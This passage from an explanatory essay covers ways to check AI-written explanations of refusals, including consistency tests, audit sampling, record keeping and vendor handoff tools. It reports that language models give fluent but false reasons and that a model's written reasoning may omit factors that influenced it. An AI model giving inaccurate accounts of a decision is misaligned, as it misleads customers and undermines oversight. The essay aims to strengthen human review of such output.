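*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* argues that a lender must also check the text after the model has written it. It proposes three tests:

- **Membership:** every factor in the letter must be one that the lender supplied.
- **Direction:** the letter must correctly state whether each factor raised or lowered the risk.
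- **Coverage:** the letter must mention the most important factor.

If a letter fails any test, the lender sends a fixed template instead. The one explanation the paper examined in detail failed all three tests, although it was fluent and gave the right risk level. At the headphones shop, "signs of use" would fail the membership test because the decision system recorded only the expired return period.

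The paper describes these tests as almost free, since they need no further call to a language model. That is true once the letter's claims have been identified, but identifying them in ordinary prose is difficult. For example, "Another loan would stretch your budget" makes a claim about income without using the word. A company can have a second model extract the claims, but that model makes mistakes too. Arunkumar compared a model's extraction of the cited facts with a human's labels for the same 200 explanations, and the two led to the same verdict on 95% of them. Most of the disagreements were dangerous, because eight explanations passed with the model's extraction but would have failed with the human's labels, while only one failed that would have passed.

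The direction test must also use the individual applicant's figures. In the credit model behind *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, income raised the predicted risk for some people and lowered it for others, and the more common effect occurred in only 53% of the cases examined. A reviewer who relied on a general rule such as "high income lowers risk" would reject some true letters and approve some false ones.

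Even an accurate comparison can fail to show that a letter is incomplete. Arunkumar tested whether measures of correctness could identify explanations that left people facing another refusal. For refusals with several reasons, the measures did no better than chance. Language models asked whether the stated reasons were correct approved nearly every explanation. When a strong model was asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, it came close to the exact answer.

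For a rule-based decision, a company can run this last test without a language model by changing the facts cited in the letter and submitting the case again. Suppose the headphones came back late and worn, but the letter mentions only the wear. If the shop changes the condition to "unused" and the system still refuses the refund, the shop knows that the letter is incomplete.

The other tests are still needed alongside this one. If the applicant with 620 points received a letter that cited only high utilisation, removing that deduction would raise her score to 655, so the letter would pass. But US law would also require the lender to mention her missed payment, because it was another principal reason.

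A letter can match the decision record and still mislead the customer if the record is wrong. When the same model both decides and explains, there may be no independent list of reasons to check the letter against. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) tests a language model's explanations of its own predictions by comparing them with SHAP values calculated for those predictions. This requires running the model many times for each applicant, so it is better suited to an audit than to every letter.

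### Are fixed templates too uninformative?

Fixed wording prevents more errors in the text than any check on generated prose, because the company approves each sentence in advance. The usual objection, that templates tell customers too little, applies when a company chooses useless wording such as "Your request does not meet our conditions." The headphones shop could use this template, with the dates filled in from its records: "We counted 30 days from your order on 1 March, so the return period ended on 31 March. You wrote to us on 4 April." This would be more useful than a friendly paragraph about wear, because a customer whose parcel took eight days to arrive would see at once that the shop had counted from the wrong date.

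*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* cites research in which readers preferred explanations written by language models over tables of SHAP attributions. Such tables are a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer generated text to a well-written template.

The objection is stronger for complaints. A customer may raise four separate points, Spain's new law requires the company to answer all of them, and no list of templates will anticipate every point. A company could let a language model write most of the reply and then have software insert the paragraph with the reason, so that the model can't alter it. The rest of the letter might still contradict that paragraph, for example by expressing sympathy about the applicant's low income, so the company would have to check that text as well.

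### A person's check and an AI label

A person who reads an explanation before it is sent can catch problems that software misses, such as a cruel phrase or a reference to an inspection that never took place. The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends human review as one defence against invented content. It also treats a lack of human review as a risk when the content is serious enough to need it.

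The check depends on the information the reviewer sees, so the screen should show each claim beside the entry that supports it. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-assessment system, does part of this by keeping the section and source of every policy passage it retrieves. The reviewer could then open the rule, but even a genuine rule may have played no part in the refusal.

Labelling the letter as AI-written costs almost nothing and does not catch errors by itself, though it may prompt a suspicious customer to ask for a review. A company could make the label more useful by printing the recorded grounds underneath: "An AI system wrote this letter. Recorded reason: return period expired." The customer could then compare the letter's explanation with the recorded reason. The label would also help an ombudsman, who might otherwise not know that a model wrote the explanation.

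### How much can an audit sample prove?

Suppose a lender sent 100,000 refusal letters last year. It draws 300 at random, compares them with the decision records and finds no false reasons. If a share $p$ of all the letters were false, the chance of such a clean sample would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The lender can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about 1%, which could still mean up to about 1,000 wrong letters. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or 100 letters, the lender would need to check a sample of about 3,000 letters and find no errors.

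The bound holds only if the auditor recognises every false reason. If she notices only one in three, as the doctors who checked AI-written replies did, the error rate could be as high as about 3%, or 3,000 letters, even after a clean sample of 300.

A random sample can also miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the letters go to applicants with borderline scores whom an underwriter refused, and the language model never receives the underwriter's notes. Half of these letters give a false reason. That is only 0.5% of all letters, so a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them:

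$$(1-0.005)^{300}\approx 0.22$$

On average, the sample would include only three letters from this group. If the lender drew a separate sample of 300 from the group's 1,000 letters, it would expect to find about 150 false ones.

The lender needs to choose such groups before it looks at the results. Refusals with several grounds and letters to women are obvious choices, because some models made more errors in both. The lender should also draw a new sample whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because letters from the old system are weak evidence about the new one.

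### What should a company keep?

An auditor can compare a letter with the decision only if the company kept both. The company should store the facts and grounds the decision system used, the prompt, the version of the language model and the exact text sent. It cannot rely on generating the letter again, because a model can produce different text from the same prompt. If the language model also made the decision, the company should keep the model's written reasoning too.

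These records let the company trace everyone who received a letter from a faulty version, but they don't prevent errors. They also can't reveal a factor that influenced a language model but didn't appear in its reasoning.

Service software keeps some of this material. Intercom's *Setting the standard for support* claims that businesses using its AI agent, Fin, can retain transcripts, summaries and other data until they resolve a case, which would support audits under Spain's law. That may be too short for refusals, because a case may count as resolved when a customer believes a false reason and gives up, and an ombudsman might ask for the records months later.

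*Zendesk AI agent conversation logs* explains that each log from Zendesk, another large supplier, shows why a customer took a particular path through the automated system. (Its publisher, eesel AI, sells its own AI for use alongside Zendesk.) The path might reveal the rule behind a refusal if the AI agent applied that rule itself. If a separate system refused the refund, the company also needs that system's record.

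### What do handoff products pass to a person?

Vendors advertise smooth transfers from an AI agent to an employee, and new laws on human access have given them another reason to do so. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building these handoffs into their AI products. But a handoff that works well for a password problem may not give a reviewer what they need to assess a refused refund.

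Intercom's *AI-Human Collaboration in Support* gives the most detailed advice. It recommends a note with the customer's request, the data collected, the results of any eligibility checks, the reason for the transfer and a suggested next step. In its example, which resembles the headphones case, a customer wants a refund for a $299 invoice that is 34 days old, but the policy allows only 30 days. The note gives the employee the basis for a refusal before anyone has refused.

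Companies have to set up this note themselves. According to Intercom's developer documentation, *Escalate to a human*, the employee receives a summary of the conversation by default. A company can add up to 10,000 characters of background, enough for the reason codes, the dates and the letter, but it has no separate field for the basis of a decision. The version for companies that use a different helpdesk doesn't include the background text.

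Intercom tells employees that they need not repeat a lookup that Fin has already done, and that their job is not to "second-guess" it. This advice saves time on routine requests but hinders review. An employee at the headphones shop who followed it would accept that the order was 34 days old and never ask when the parcel arrived.

The other large suppliers describe the context more loosely. Salesforce claims that a smooth handoff preserves context and has "access to all the right customer data". Its advice on voice agents promises "higher-quality data" for employees, fewer transfers and an AI agent that is a better "gatekeeper". These claims concern customer data, not the grounds for a decision. A shop could store its reason codes in the customer's file, but the reviewer would then have the reason because of the shop's own design.

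Genesys says that its virtual agents store the conversation history and add wrap-up codes, which label how a conversation ended. A code such as "refund refused" would record the outcome but not the reason for it. In *Agentic Virtual Agents*, a post on the company's developer forum, a user believes that the employee also sees an automatic summary, but asks whether this depends on another Genesys product.

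The eesel AI guide *How to set up Zendesk AI agent handoff* warns companies not to assume that a complete summary will arrive with the conversation and advises them to test what the employee receives. According to eesel AI's *Zendesk AI agent escalation rules*, the AI agent can no longer reply in that conversation after the transfer. This at least prevents it from repeating a false reason there while the employee investigates.

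Some products pass on a field called "reason", but it usually describes why the customer made contact or was transferred, rather than why the system made its decision. In Twilio's developer guide, the reason is why the customer needs a person. Webex, Cisco's customer-service software, summarises why the customer made contact and why the call was transferred. Microsoft describes context variables that help send a conversation to the right employee. These details help with routing, but an employee could have all of them and still not know why the system refused the refund.

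Pricing may also affect how often AI agents hand conversations over to humans. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, and Intercom's documentation states that an escalation is not a billable resolution. This makes human help cheaper for the company that buys the software. But the vendor may earn more when a customer accepts the AI agent's answer, whether or not the reason it gave was true.

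A reviewer needs the customer's original message, the letter explaining the decision, every recorded ground for the decision, the data behind those grounds and the rule applied. The reviewer also needs authority to change the outcome and, separately, to correct the letter. Colorado's draft rules cover much of this for the decision, but an applicant who was rightly refused for a reason other than the one stated also needs a new letter.

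### Which safeguards suit which decision?

The table shows a suggested combination of safeguards for each kind of case. The costs use the earlier assumption of two minutes per letter at £24 an hour.

| Safeguard | Cost and delay | Refund of 180 euros | Rejected complaint | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasons only | Setup work, no delay per letter | Yes | Yes, using the case handler's findings | Yes |
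| Automatic comparison | Setup work, then seconds per letter | For any generated text | Yes, as a first filter | Yes |
| Fixed wording for the reason | Drafting and updates, no delay | Yes | Only for standard points | Yes |
| Check before sending | 80p per letter, plus waiting time | Only when software finds a mismatch | Every letter | Mismatches and cases decided by a person |
| Audit samples | £240 for 300 letters, no delay | Yes | Yes | Yes, with separate samples for rare groups |
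| Keeping records | Storage, no delay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI label | Almost none | If a model wrote the text | If a model wrote the text | If a model wrote the text |
| Full record for a reviewer | Staff time for each request | On request | On request, with a new reviewer | On request |

For a small refund, the customer benefits from a quick answer, and most refusals have one of a few standard reasons. A template with dates is enough for these refusals, and regularly checking a sample of them could reveal a faulty reason code.

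A decision to reject a complaint usually depends on findings that no scoring system recorded. The case handler should write these down before the language model drafts the reply, because otherwise there is nothing reliable to compare the draft with. The handler already knows the evidence, so a final check takes little extra work, and it adds little delay when the company has weeks to answer.

A refused loan justifies more work because a false reason can lead an applicant to spend months fixing the wrong problem. A US lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant, so it has time to hold a suspicious letter for a day. Lenders could still send most scorecard-based letters automatically, using approved wording and checking the stated reasons against the recorded deductions.

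If a language model makes the loan decision itself, the lender has no scorecard deductions to put into a template or compare with the letter. The lender would have to test the stated reasons by rerunning the decision, perhaps many times. A system that records the grounds for each decision as it makes it is easier to check and would probably cost less to run.
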